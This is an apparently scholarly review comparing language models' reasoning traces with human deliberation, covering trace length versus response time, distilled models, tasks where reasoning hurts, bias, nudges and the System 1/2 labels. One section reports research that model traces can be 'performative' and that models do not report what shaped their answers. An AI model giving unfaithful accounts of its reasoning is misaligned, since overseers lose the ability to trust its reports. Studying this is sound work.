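Length alone had almost no effect, so the gain must have come from what the traces contained. Traces can therefore help a model answer, at least on questions it can't answer immediately. But the comparisons with human response time mostly use questions that the model can answer immediately. On those, GPT-OSS-120B writes tokens it apparently doesn't need, and it still writes more of them for the items that take people longer. The token count on these questions therefore doesn't measure how much work the model needed to do.

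### The same match at every effort setting

Hu and Wang asked whether the match between trace length and response time depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort, which gave them 12 correlations per setting. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. To average and compare them, the researchers used the Fisher scale, which stretches out the differences between high correlations:

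z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The averages were 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. On this scale, 0.57 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.52, so it differs from the 0.57 that de Varda and colleagues reported for R1. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn during training how to distribute tokens over problems, and that the effort setting doesn't change how they do so. They add that a coincidental match would be unlikely to persist when the effort setting changed.

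The intervention was very mild, though. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The setting changed token counts more on the logic and relational problems, but the change was still small next to the differences between tasks. If a model writes the same number of tokens about each item at two settings, the correlation with human time has to be the same at both, whatever the tokens measure. Hu and Wang ran this check themselves, and they describe the setting as an upper limit on how much the model may write that doesn't control how much it actually writes.

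A stronger intervention might not have changed the correlation either. The researchers take the logarithm of trace length, so doubling every trace adds log 2 to every value and leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation would change only if the setting lengthened some traces by a larger factor than others. A model could therefore waste half its tokens at high effort and still match people as well as before.

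The statistics are inconclusive too. For each pair of settings, Hu and Wang computed a Bayes factor comparing the hypothesis that the setting changes the match with the hypothesis that it doesn't. The values were between 0.41 and 0.43. At 0.41, the data are about 2.4 times as probable if the setting makes no difference, and evidence is usually considered moderate only when that ratio is at least three. Someone who began with even odds would still think there was a 29 percent chance that the setting has an effect. Hu and Wang acknowledge that 12 pairs are few and put more weight on how close the three averages are, but the averages would be close anyway if the traces barely changed.

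### Sums that people find harder

The same study has better evidence on the complaint about trivial sums. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without a carry versus sums with one, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. They ran each comparison with the problems written in digits and in words, on two models at three effort settings, for a total of 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the models wrote more about the version that people find harder. In the exception, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort wrote almost the same amount about one-digit and two-digit problems written in words.

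The effort setting hardly affected the traces on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times than to 48 independent ones. Some of the harder problems are also longer. A sum of three numbers gives a model more to restate than a sum of two, so its trace could be longer even if the sum is no harder for it.

Carrying is a more informative test, because 27 + 18 requires a carry but is no longer than 21 + 18, which doesn't. When the problems were in digits, people took reliably longer if there was a carry, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote reliably more at all three settings. When the problems were in words, neither difference was reliable. GPT-OSS-20B reproduced this pattern less closely. Hu and Wang argue that if the models were simply wordy, the length of their traces would be unlikely to track human difficulty this closely, or to track it better in the larger model.

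A reliable effect in digits and an unreliable one in words don't show that the effects differ in size. The researchers would need to test that difference directly. The argument would be reasonable if the pattern were firmly established.

Hu and Wang's result for one- and two-digit sums and Vankov and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-120B used similar numbers of tokens for both can both be right. Hu and Wang counted only the direction of each difference, so a few extra tokens on a two-digit sum were enough to count as a success. The contrasts show that the models respond to what makes a sum harder, but not that their traces grow as steeply as human response times.

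### Models trained to imitate reasoning traces

Both sides of this dispute accept that models learn during training how much to write, but they disagree about whether that learning amounts to copying. The six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces offer a test. If a model can learn to write more about harder problems by copying long solutions to them, these six should have done so.

In the experiment by Hu, Peng and colleagues, the average correlation between the imitators' token counts and human response time was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for comparable instruct models. The imitators' token counts were therefore a worse guide to what people find hard than those of the instruct models, even though the imitators gave more correct answers (90.0 percent against 85.7 percent).

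This is a problem for the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because copying long solutions was not enough to produce the match. The training examples presumably covered problems other than those in the six tasks, so the imitators may have learned R1's pattern on the training problems and failed to extend it.

Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model was trained. Reinforcement learning rewards R1 for correct answers, so long stretches of reasoning tend to persist only if they help to reach one. A model trained by imitation gets the same training signal from every token, whether it is a crucial step or filler. The researchers conclude that human-like patterns in reasoning length emerge from reinforcement learning. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56 without being trained as a reasoning model. Much of the match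 therefore doesn't depend on R1's training, although imitating R1's traces seems to weaken it.

They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which the imitators multiply the length of their output by about 2.44 regardless of how complex the problem is. The figure comes from comparing tokens per correct answer in each imitator and its instruct counterpart. It describes averages and can't explain the weaker match with people. Multiplying every trace by 2.44 would have left the correlation at 0.53, just as doubling every trace would. The imitators must have lengthened their traces much more on some items than on others, in a way that had little to do with how hard people found the items.

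A comparison of individual items supports this. Hu, Peng and colleagues recorded which items in each task led a model to write more than usual, and correlated these patterns between models. The imitators' patterns correlated with R1's at only 0.32, no better than the instruct models' (0.39). So the imitators picked up the length of R1's traces but not which problems R1 writes most about. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since the researchers counted only the trace for the imitators but the whole output for the instruct models.

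### Traces that don't report the computation

In a separate letter, which Hu and Wang summarize, Y. Hu objected instead that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences later tokens without representing the computation that leads to the answer. For example, a model might write out a column addition while its layers compute the total in some other way. Researchers call a trace faithful if it represents the computation that leads to the answer.

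De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict how long people think. People's accounts of their own thinking aren't fully reliable either, but psychologists still learn from how long the thinking took. *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (Jessica, 2026) describes a broader version of this argument. People use it to defend applying words like "reasoning" and "belief" to machines, on the grounds that it's unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model when humans don't achieve it.

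The reply is right about the correlation, which exists whether or not the traces are faithful. But the analogy fails because the two measurements work differently. A psychologist times a person with a clock, and the result doesn't depend on how much the person says afterwards. The token count is the length of the model's account, so if a model adds three paragraphs of explanation that play no part in the answer, its measured effort goes up.

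Models seem to write a good deal of text that contributes little to their answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often checks its answer several times after reaching the correct one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps had minimal influence on the answers to maths questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to find the point at which the model had settled on its final answer. Stopping there saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

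People also keep checking after they have an answer, so this alone doesn't distinguish them from models. But it means that a trace's length can't show when the model reached its answer. Researchers can't correct for the extra length by subtracting a fixed amount, because Goodfire found that it varies with the difficulty of the task. *Performative Thinking?*, a study of models trained from scratch on worked derivations, describes the correlation between trace length and problem complexity as brittle.

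Other findings make it hard to dismiss traces as irrelevant to the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, conclude that traces do affect answers, although models don't report the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes some apparent unfaithfulness to incomplete traces, which omit something that influenced the answer but don't misrepresent the rest.

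An incomplete trace understates effort, the opposite of the error padding causes, because the token count leaves out whatever the model computed without writing it down. Recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning, so trace length misses some of their work.

### Success and failure on the same problem

Even if trace length were a perfect measure of effort, a correlation across items wouldn't show whether people and models put in extra effort when it helps. In an example with invented numbers, people and a model each attempt four puzzles many times, and half of the attempts at each puzzle succeed.

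| Puzzle | People, right | People, wrong | People, average | Model, right | Model, wrong | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 s | 8 s | 10 s | 80 tokens | 120 tokens | 100 tokens |
| B | 24 s | 16 s | 20 s | 160 tokens | 240 tokens | 200 tokens |
| C | 48 s | 32 s | 40 s | 320 tokens | 480 tokens | 400 tokens |
| D | 96 s | 64 s | 80 s | 640 tokens | 960 tokens | 800 tokens |

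People's average time and the model's average trace length both double from each puzzle to the next, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. But on every puzzle, people take 50 percent longer when they succeed than when they fail, while the model writes 50 percent more when it fails. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this difference.

Wang's comparison of right and wrong attempts at the same item showed such a difference on the visual puzzles. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the results for all three tasks were as follows:

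| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer when right | 26% longer when wrong |
| Everyday causes | 11% longer when right (not statistically significant) | 39% longer when wrong |
| Relational problems, each group analyzed separately | 52% longer when right | 36% longer when right |
| Relational problems, both groups analyzed together | 60% longer when right | 65% longer when wrong |

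On the visual puzzles, it matters a great deal whether successful and failed attempts are compared on the same puzzle. People take longer on harder puzzles and fail them more often, which makes failures look slow. Across all puzzles, successful attempts lasted only about 8 percent longer than failed ones, so pooling the puzzles would have hidden most of the difference seen within each puzzle. Ballon and colleagues had the same problem when they found that shorter traces were more often right, because they couldn't control for how hard each question was.

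The relational problems fit the pattern less clearly. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, both took longer on the problems they got right. The joint analysis covered only the 58 problems that both had attempted, and it used both groups' times to estimate how long each problem normally takes. People made far more attempts, so their times largely determined these estimates, and the models' failures looked long by comparison. The models made so few errors that neither result is reliable. The opposite tendencies on the visual puzzles may therefore depend on the kind of task.

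People and models also used the extra time differently. People spent part of it on the visual puzzles editing the grid. After Wang took the number of edits into account, the gap in time between successes and failures fell from 27 to 13 percent. The models' failed traces on these puzzles contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length. On the relational problems, the failed traces were more repetitive. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong.

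Wang interprets the difference through the value of continuing. A solver who weighs effort against results should go on as long as this quantity is positive:

value of one more step = E[V(next) − V(now)] − κ

V(now) is the value of stopping with the best answer so far, V(next) is that value after one more step, E is the expected value, and κ is the value given up by taking the step. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and another minute of work would raise the chance of finding it from 40 to 45 percent. The expected gain is half a point, so someone who values a minute at 0.3 points should continue, while someone who values it at 0.7 points should stop.

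A person who gives up on a puzzle early may think they are unlikely to make progress, or that the puzzle is not worth the effort. A model may keep going because it overestimates its chances, or because its training penalized extra text very little. Training could even reward a long trace for features unrelated to a correct answer. The existing data can't separate these explanations, partly because each model attempted each item only once.

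Wang proposes testing whether the extra tokens help by giving the same model the same item many times, with a randomly chosen limit on trace length, and recording how often it succeeds at each limit. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, long failures may be a side effect of a strategy that solves more problems overall. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens do little to help solve the problem. An enforced limit would be certain to shorten the longest traces, unlike the effort setting on GPT-OSS.

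## What changes when a model reasons before it answers

Wang's proposed experiment would vary the limit on the length of a trace. Researchers have run the simplest version on many tasks, giving a model the same items with no trace and with a trace of any length, then comparing the answers. If a trace does for a model what deliberation does for people, the model's answers should change in the same direction as people's do when they stop to think.

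Improvement in both people and models when they reason first is weak evidence that a model's reasoning trace resembles human deliberation. A trace gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results, so it should help with most hard problems whether or not it resembles deliberation. Tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate are more informative, because extra computation alone gives no reason to expect a model to do worse on them too.

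In the two-response paradigm, people remember their first answer when they give the second and may stick to it, whereas a model tested with and without reasoning starts from scratch each time. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if the same model, with the same parameters, answers both ways. Some researchers instead compare a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason, so a difference between them may come from training rather than from the reasoning trace.

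### Tasks that people do worse when they think

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They built much larger versions of the tasks for models and relied on the original studies for the effects on people.

One task is to learn an artificial grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street. Every route from start to finish spells a word. People who have seen some of these words can often tell new ones from fakes without being able to explain how, and in some but not all studies, they do worse when told to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues showed models 15 words from a grammar and asked whether another word belonged to it. The fakes differed from a real word by one letter, and guessing would be right half the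 time. Over 4,400 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 percent without a reasoning trace to 64.4 percent with one. The largest drop they report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview.

In the face task, the model sees a face and has to find the same person among five pictures. All the faces in a problem fit the same description of age, hair, eye color and so on, so describing them in words doesn't help.

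In a third task, the model learns which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to. One feature gives the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle has a unique license plate. The model goes through the list with feedback until it gets all ten right or has done 15 rounds. People who try to explain the groups tend to look for a general rule, and the exceptions then slow them down. GPT-4o behaved similarly when it wrote a reasoning trace, getting stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the rule.

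| Task | GPT-4o without a trace | GPT-4o with a trace | Other models with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six of seven worse |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | Five of five worse, one not significantly |
| Groups with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds | Two of two slower |
| Contradictory statements | 53.2% | 93.9% | Mixed |
| Tilted cups | 38% | 40% | No significant change |
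| Choosing an apartment | 80% | 87% | Two better, one much worse |

On the last three tasks, the models didn't show the same decline as people when they reasoned first. People get worse at spotting a contradiction between two statements after explaining how both could be true. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B got much better at it with a reasoning trace, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did better than GPT-4o without one, mostly lost a few points. In the cup task, the model judges how full a glass must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as in another glass. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but a trace made no reliable difference to any model.

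In the apartment task, the participant picks the best of four apartments from a long list of their good and bad features. People in the original experiment saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. Most models chose better when they reasoned before answering. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which often failed to give any answer after reasoning. The table shows results for the easiest set of choices.

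Liu and colleagues explain the split by the limits that people and models share. Both describe faces badly in words, but a model knows more formal logic than the average participant and doesn't have to remember the apartments, because the whole list is in its prompt. This explanation is reasonable, but it could fit almost any result, since a match counts as a shared limit and a mismatch as a difference in abilities. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks may have removed some of the human effects.

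To check whether their choice of tasks was better than chance at finding losses from reasoning, the researchers compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a reasoning trace. None of 100,000 random draws from the earlier results had as large an average loss. But the 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are much less independent than this calculation assumes.

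The vehicle task also shows that reasoning can hurt people and models similarly under very different conditions. A person has to memorize ten vehicles, while the model has every earlier vehicle and its correct group in the prompt and seems to look them up when it answers without a trace. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match license plates, writing a trace no longer hurt performance. The models had therefore done worse because they used the trace to search for a rule.

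### Newer models on related tasks

All these models date from 2024. Later experiments have found similar losses, but on other tasks or with less direct comparisons. The closest is *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), in which people, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini learned two artificial grammars. All three did better on the simpler grammar, and GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini. This again compares two different models, and o3-mini is small, so the reasoning trace may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

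*SyntaxBench* (2026) avoids that problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. When the prompt included one solved example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent without reasoning and 81.9 percent with it on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four of the tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning traces went with more errors on questions about what other people know or believe. Harder questions could cause both the longer traces and the errors, but limiting the length of the trace reduced the problem, which suggests that some of the extra text contributed to the errors. Tang found that extended thinking helped with some kinds of trick question and hurt with others.

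So a reasoning trace can still make newer models worse. None of these experiments repeats Liu and colleagues' six tasks, and it is unknown whether today's best models would lose accuracy on the same three.

### Stereotypes and other learned associations

Some psychologists think implicit bias comes from statistical learning, the same kind of learning people use to pick up artificial grammars. The usual measure of implicit bias is the implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Someone who responds faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant" presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. In these psychologists' view, such associations form because certain words and experiences keep occurring together, whatever a person consciously believes.

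In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) predicted that if reasoning disrupts what models have picked up from statistical patterns, as it seemed to with the grammars, it should also weaken their stereotypes.

They gave models lists of words such as "salary" and "wedding" and asked them to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. For this stereotype, the score is:

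bias = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57. The maximum is 1, zero means no bias, and a negative score means bias in the opposite direction to the stereotype. The table shows averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs of each.

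| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.1 provides the best evidence on the effect of reasoning because it is the same model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. The result for Llama means little because its prompt told it to think step by step but also not to write any additional text.

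Across all the models combined, bias fell significantly on 10 of the 15 stereotypes. It fell most for associations between gender and career (from 0.83 to 0.35), followed by race and guilt (from 0.99 to 0.56). Scores for skin tone, weight, Judaism, eating habits and English learners didn't change significantly. Skin tone stayed at 0.99. Apsel and Jones suggest that "light" and "dark" have so many other meanings that models may not treat the pairing as a stereotype.

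A repeat of the experiment tested the statistical-learning account with words that aren't about social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. Models without reasoning paired words like "restore" with pleasant things and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning should have weakened these associations too, but it didn't. The scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models rose slightly, though not significantly.

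The account therefore fails as a general explanation of what reasoning does, at least on the evidence of these eight words. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning brings in values that developers teach their models, which cover racism and sexism but not the word "cause". Some individual results fit this explanation better, because a general weakening would move scores toward zero and these look more like overcorrection. Claude's score for gender and power went from 0.70 to −0.25, and its score for weight went from −0.13 to −0.72.

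People's explicit opinions also tend to be less biased than their scores on implicit tests, so Claude's change resembles the human difference. The tasks are less alike, because an implicit association test measures response times in milliseconds, which people can't easily control, while the model openly assigns names to words. Apsel and Jones didn't analyze the traces, so they can't tell whether Claude first produced the stereotyped answer and then suppressed it, as the corrective theory predicts, or considered its values from the start.

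### Nudges

A nudge, such as a preselected default, changes how people choose without changing or forbidding any of the options. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models in a game that other researchers had already run with people. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes with the values hidden, spends points to reveal some of the values, and picks a basket.

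People took the default basket 88 percent of the time, but chose the same basket only 51 percent of the time when the game offered no default. GPT-4o and three other models took the default every time. The default was usually a good basket, so taking it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Other nudges were less helpful. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 35 percent of the time, and most of the older or smaller models took it significantly more often.

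The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. Reasoning before answering wasn't enough by itself, because o3 Mini does this too and was one of the four models that accepted every default. Asking older models to reason step by step didn't remove their excess sensitivity either.

Cherep and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort within three of the strong models. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults and 64 percent of early suggestions. Both figures fell as effort increased, and at medium effort all three models accepted defaults less often than people did. More reasoning therefore brought GPT-5's acceptance of defaults closer to the human rate at first, then below it. With a default present, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100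 times as much at medium.

Highlighting gave a less consistent result. The game made one row of prizes cheaper to reveal, which helps only if that row matters most. When another row mattered more, people still started with the cheaper row 57 percent of the time. GPT-5 did this less often as its reasoning effort increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often.

More reasoning can also make some nudges stronger. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated online grocery store. With high reasoning, defaults influenced the models less on average, but nudges that appeal to social influence affected them more. Defaults lost influence mainly in each company's larger model, while social influence grew mainly in the smaller ones. The effect of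 reasoning in this study therefore depended on both the kind of nudge and the model.

### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

A player in Cherep and colleagues' game must decide what to look at and what to conclude from it, and the final score combines both decisions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates them.

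The player has four buttons, A to D. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the button that favors red. Only the final answer earns points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn which one favors red. Of 50 people, 46 completed 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400 games per reasoning setting.

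For the conclusion, the best possible policy is easy to state. The player starts with a belief of 1/4 for each button and updates it after every press:

new belief in k = old belief in k × probability of the color if k is the biased button, divided by the sum of these products over all four buttons

Button A shows red with a probability of 0.9 if it is the biased button and 0.5 if it isn't, so seeing red raises the belief that A is biased from 0.25 to 0.375. If A then shows green, the belief drops to 0.107, because the biased button rarely shows green. At the end, the ideal player names the button most likely to be biased.

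The best way to gather evidence has no such formula, partly because the player can't know which buttons will be available later. Guiomar and colleagues trained a small program by reinforcement learning to choose buttons, and treat it as close to optimal. They can then split a player's shortfall in two:

- loss from inference = success with the player's own evidence and the ideal conclusion − the player's actual success
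- loss from sampling = success with the trained program's evidence and the ideal conclusion − success with the player's own evidence and the ideal conclusion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference player wins 75 percent of games and a model wins 50 percent. If drawing the ideal conclusion from the model's own evidence would have won 70 percent, the model loses 20 percentage points by drawing poor conclusions and 5 by pressing the wrong buttons.

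People won about 61 percent of their games, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well, but the top quarter of people did about 7 points better. Extended reasoning helped the models mainly by letting them draw better conclusions from evidence, and the best reasoning models did this as well as people, sometimes better. It helped much less with gathering evidence, where the best models came close to the lower three quarters of people but remained well behind the top quarter.

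### One decision model for people and language models

Two players can win equally often for different reasons, so Guiomar and colleagues also fitted the same mathematical model to the choices of people and language models. It keeps a running score h for each button and updates all four after each press:

h(new) = (1 − β) · h(old) + evidence from the latest press

The memory parameter β controls how much weight the player gives to earlier evidence. At 0, all evidence counts equally. At 0.5, each round halves the weight of everything before it, so the player is forgetful. A negative value makes early evidence count more than late evidence, so the player is stubborn.

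The strategy parameter κ determines how strongly these scores influence the choice:

probability of choosing a button ∝ exp(κh) × ω × availability

If A has shown red twice, the belief in A is 0.52. A player with perfect memory and κ = 0 ignores this belief and picks A a quarter of the time. With κ = 1, the player picks A 52 percent of the time, in proportion to the belief, and with κ = 2, 78 percent of the time. With a very large κ, the player always picks the most likely button. The model has separate values of κ for gathering evidence and for the final choice.

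The choice bias ω is a set of four weights for preferring some letters over others regardless of the evidence. It also has separate values for the two phases. The last parameter, θ, measures awareness of which buttons are available. The availability term is 1 for an available button and 1/θ for an unavailable one, so a player with a high θ rarely tries to press an unavailable button. The interface prevented people from pressing unavailable buttons.

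The table shows some of the fitted values. In their list of values, Guiomar and colleagues label the two human rows "base" and "extended", presumably meaning the lower three quarters and the top quarter.

| Player | Memory β | κ, gathering evidence | κ, final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference player | −0.02 | 0.61 | 9.97 |
| People, lower three quarters | −0.03 | 0.38 | 1.18 |
| People, top quarter | −0.06 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
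| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | −0.04 | 0.08 | 2.34 |

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B was no longer stubborn and Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer forgetful. GPT-5 had shown little of either problem. The final choices of all three models depended much more on the evidence. Reasoning also generally reduced the models' bias toward particular letters and made them less likely to choose missing buttons.

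The models' choices of what to press hardly depended on the evidence at either setting, whereas people's did, and the value for the top quarter of people was almost the same as the reference player's. This is the clearest difference between people and models in the study. It is somewhat uncertain because Guiomar and colleagues assume that κ stays constant within a game, and the fit for gathering evidence was occasionally poor, possibly because players adapted during play.

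The paper concludes that reasoning makes models more human-like. Its values fit a simpler description at least as well: reasoning makes models better at drawing conclusions, and people happen to lie between bad models and the ideal. At low reasoning, GPT-5's final-choice value was 0.61 below that of the lower three quarters of people. At high reasoning it was 1.16 above, so more reasoning took GPT-5 further from most people, though closer to the top quarter. Grok 3 mini started above both human groups and moved further from both.

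Simulated players with the fitted values reproduced the main results, including success rates and the two kinds of loss, so the fitted model summarizes the choices well. This doesn't mean that a language model keeps four running scores, and "memory" is a loose name for β because the language model has every earlier result in its prompt.

### Whether models without a trace resemble hurried people

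If a direct answer is like fast thinking, a model that answers without a reasoning trace should play like a person in a hurry. Guiomar and colleagues didn't put people under a deadline or a memory load, so they have no hurried players to compare with the model. Their participants were still fairly quick, since a hundred games in a one-hour session leaves less than four seconds per choice on average.

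The weaker models without extended reasoning mostly played badly. They gained almost nothing from additional evidence, since their success rates stayed about the same however many rounds they had. Some strongly favored one letter. When gathering evidence, Llama 3.1 8B had a weight of 0.92 for A, where 0.25 would mean no preference. The human weights were all between 0.21 and 0.29. Hurried people might show some of these patterns, but nobody has measured this.

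For several of these models, both values of κ are 0.00, which means that their choices didn't depend on the evidence. Their memory values, many of them close to 1, are therefore meaningless and don't show that the models are forgetful. The 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments, had this problem. Training on human choices evidently didn't lead it to make human-like choices in a new game.

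A low reasoning setting didn't always mean poor play, either. Claude Sonnet 4, listed only at the basic setting, had near-perfect memory and a final-choice value of 2.41, higher than either human group. Giving people a deadline in this game would show whether hurrying lowers their κ, distorts their memory or strengthens their letter preferences. It would also show whether any model without a reasoning trace matches hurried people on these measures.

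### The System 1 and System 2 labels

AI researchers often describe direct answers as System 1 and reasoning traces as System 2, as in the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). An earlier preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), also described written reasoning as a System 2 process, although ChatGPT-4 solved most of their problems without it. Developers have built the idea into their products. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a "fast-thinking" and a "slow-thinking" mode. Its training examples include a block reserved for reasoning, which is empty for the fast mode and filled in for the slow one.

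The labels System 1 and System 2 partly fit, because a reasoning trace, like human deliberation, takes longer, uses more resources and usually helps with problems that need several steps. But the two systems are also defined by effort and working memory, and an empty reasoning block is not evidence about either. On De Neys's account, people also start to deliberate without being told to when they feel uncertain, whereas a user of Hunyuan-A13B selects the mode with a tag.

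Halimeh and colleagues use the System 1 and System 2 labels more carefully than most. They treat the two reasoning settings as stand-ins for the two systems and claim only that the behavior is similar. To check this, they confirm that more reasoning improves performance on a standard System 2 task. But any change that makes a model more accurate would pass this check, including switching to a larger model that answers immediately.

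A better check is to find a judgment that people make differently when hurried, and see whether removing a model's reasoning trace has the same effect. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. In several experiments, people drew this kind of conclusion less often under time pressure or with a memory load, though other psychologists dispute the finding. If it holds, and if the labels are right, models should read "some" more literally without a trace.

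Kou and colleagues tested 40 open models, and in 30 of them reasoning made the reading of "some", "or" or both more literal. With reasoning on, the share of responses that took "some" to mean "not all" fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 51 in Qwen3-32B. Reasoning also improved Qwen3-8B's understanding of figurative language, so it didn't make the model more literal about everything.

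The effect also depended on how long the model reasoned. Compared with its answers without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 128 tokens, and 22 points less often when they stopped it after 1,024. These opposite shifts are hard to describe as a switch from one system to another.

Four of the 40 models moved toward "not all" when they reasoned, as did both versions of DeepSeek-V4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved one way when the question required a yes or no and the other way when it offered three options. These differences suggest that the effect of a reasoning trace on an answer depends on the model's training and the form of the question. Researchers would therefore do better to report whether a model wrote a trace, and how long it was, than to assign its answer to a system.

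## What a match between human and model measurements can establish

People and a model might give the same answers, find the same items hard, or follow the same procedure, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Calling a model's direct answer "System 1" suggests that people and models follow the same procedure, but most of the evidence supports a weaker claim.

Different procedures can produce closely matching measurements, as sorting playing cards shows. Anna repeatedly takes the lowest card from the unsorted pile and puts it at the end of a row, until the pile is gone. Ben takes the cards as they come and inserts each one into his row, comparing it with the highest card there and working down. They end up with the same row. For 10, 20 and 40 shuffled cards, Anna makes 45, 190 and 780 comparisons, while Ben makes about 30, 111 and 426 on average. The logarithms of these numbers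 correlate almost perfectly, and the piles that take Anna more comparisons also take Ben more. But if the 40 cards are already in order, Anna still makes 780 comparisons, while Ben makes only 39.

### The bird and the car

The correlation that de Varda and colleagues found between the length of models' reasoning traces and people's response times is a match in difficulty. In a letter responding to their paper, Dujmović compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car. According to Hu and Wang's summary, he argued that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. One way to fill in the analogy is that birds and cars both take longer on longer trips and in a headwind, so their travel times would correlate across trips even though only the car has an engine.

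De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a robust finding at the rational level, not the algorithmic one, and agreed that more evidence is needed. They were relying on a distinction between levels of explanation best known from the vision scientist David Marr. The rational level concerns the problem a system solves and what a good solution requires. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure the system follows, and a third level concerns the physical parts that carry it out. At the rational level, the match needs an explanation, which may lie in the items themselves, since some items take more work than others for almost any solver.

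This defense is reasonable, but it means giving up any claim that humans and models share a procedure. According to Vankov and colleagues, de Varda and colleagues also took their results in the original paper to challenge the view that human-like thinking requires a symbolic architecture, one that applies rules to explicit symbols. That conclusion is about procedure, so it fits poorly with the defense. Vankov and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models themselves carry out symbolic processes, so even a perfect match wouldn't settle whether human-like thinking requires a symbolic architecture.

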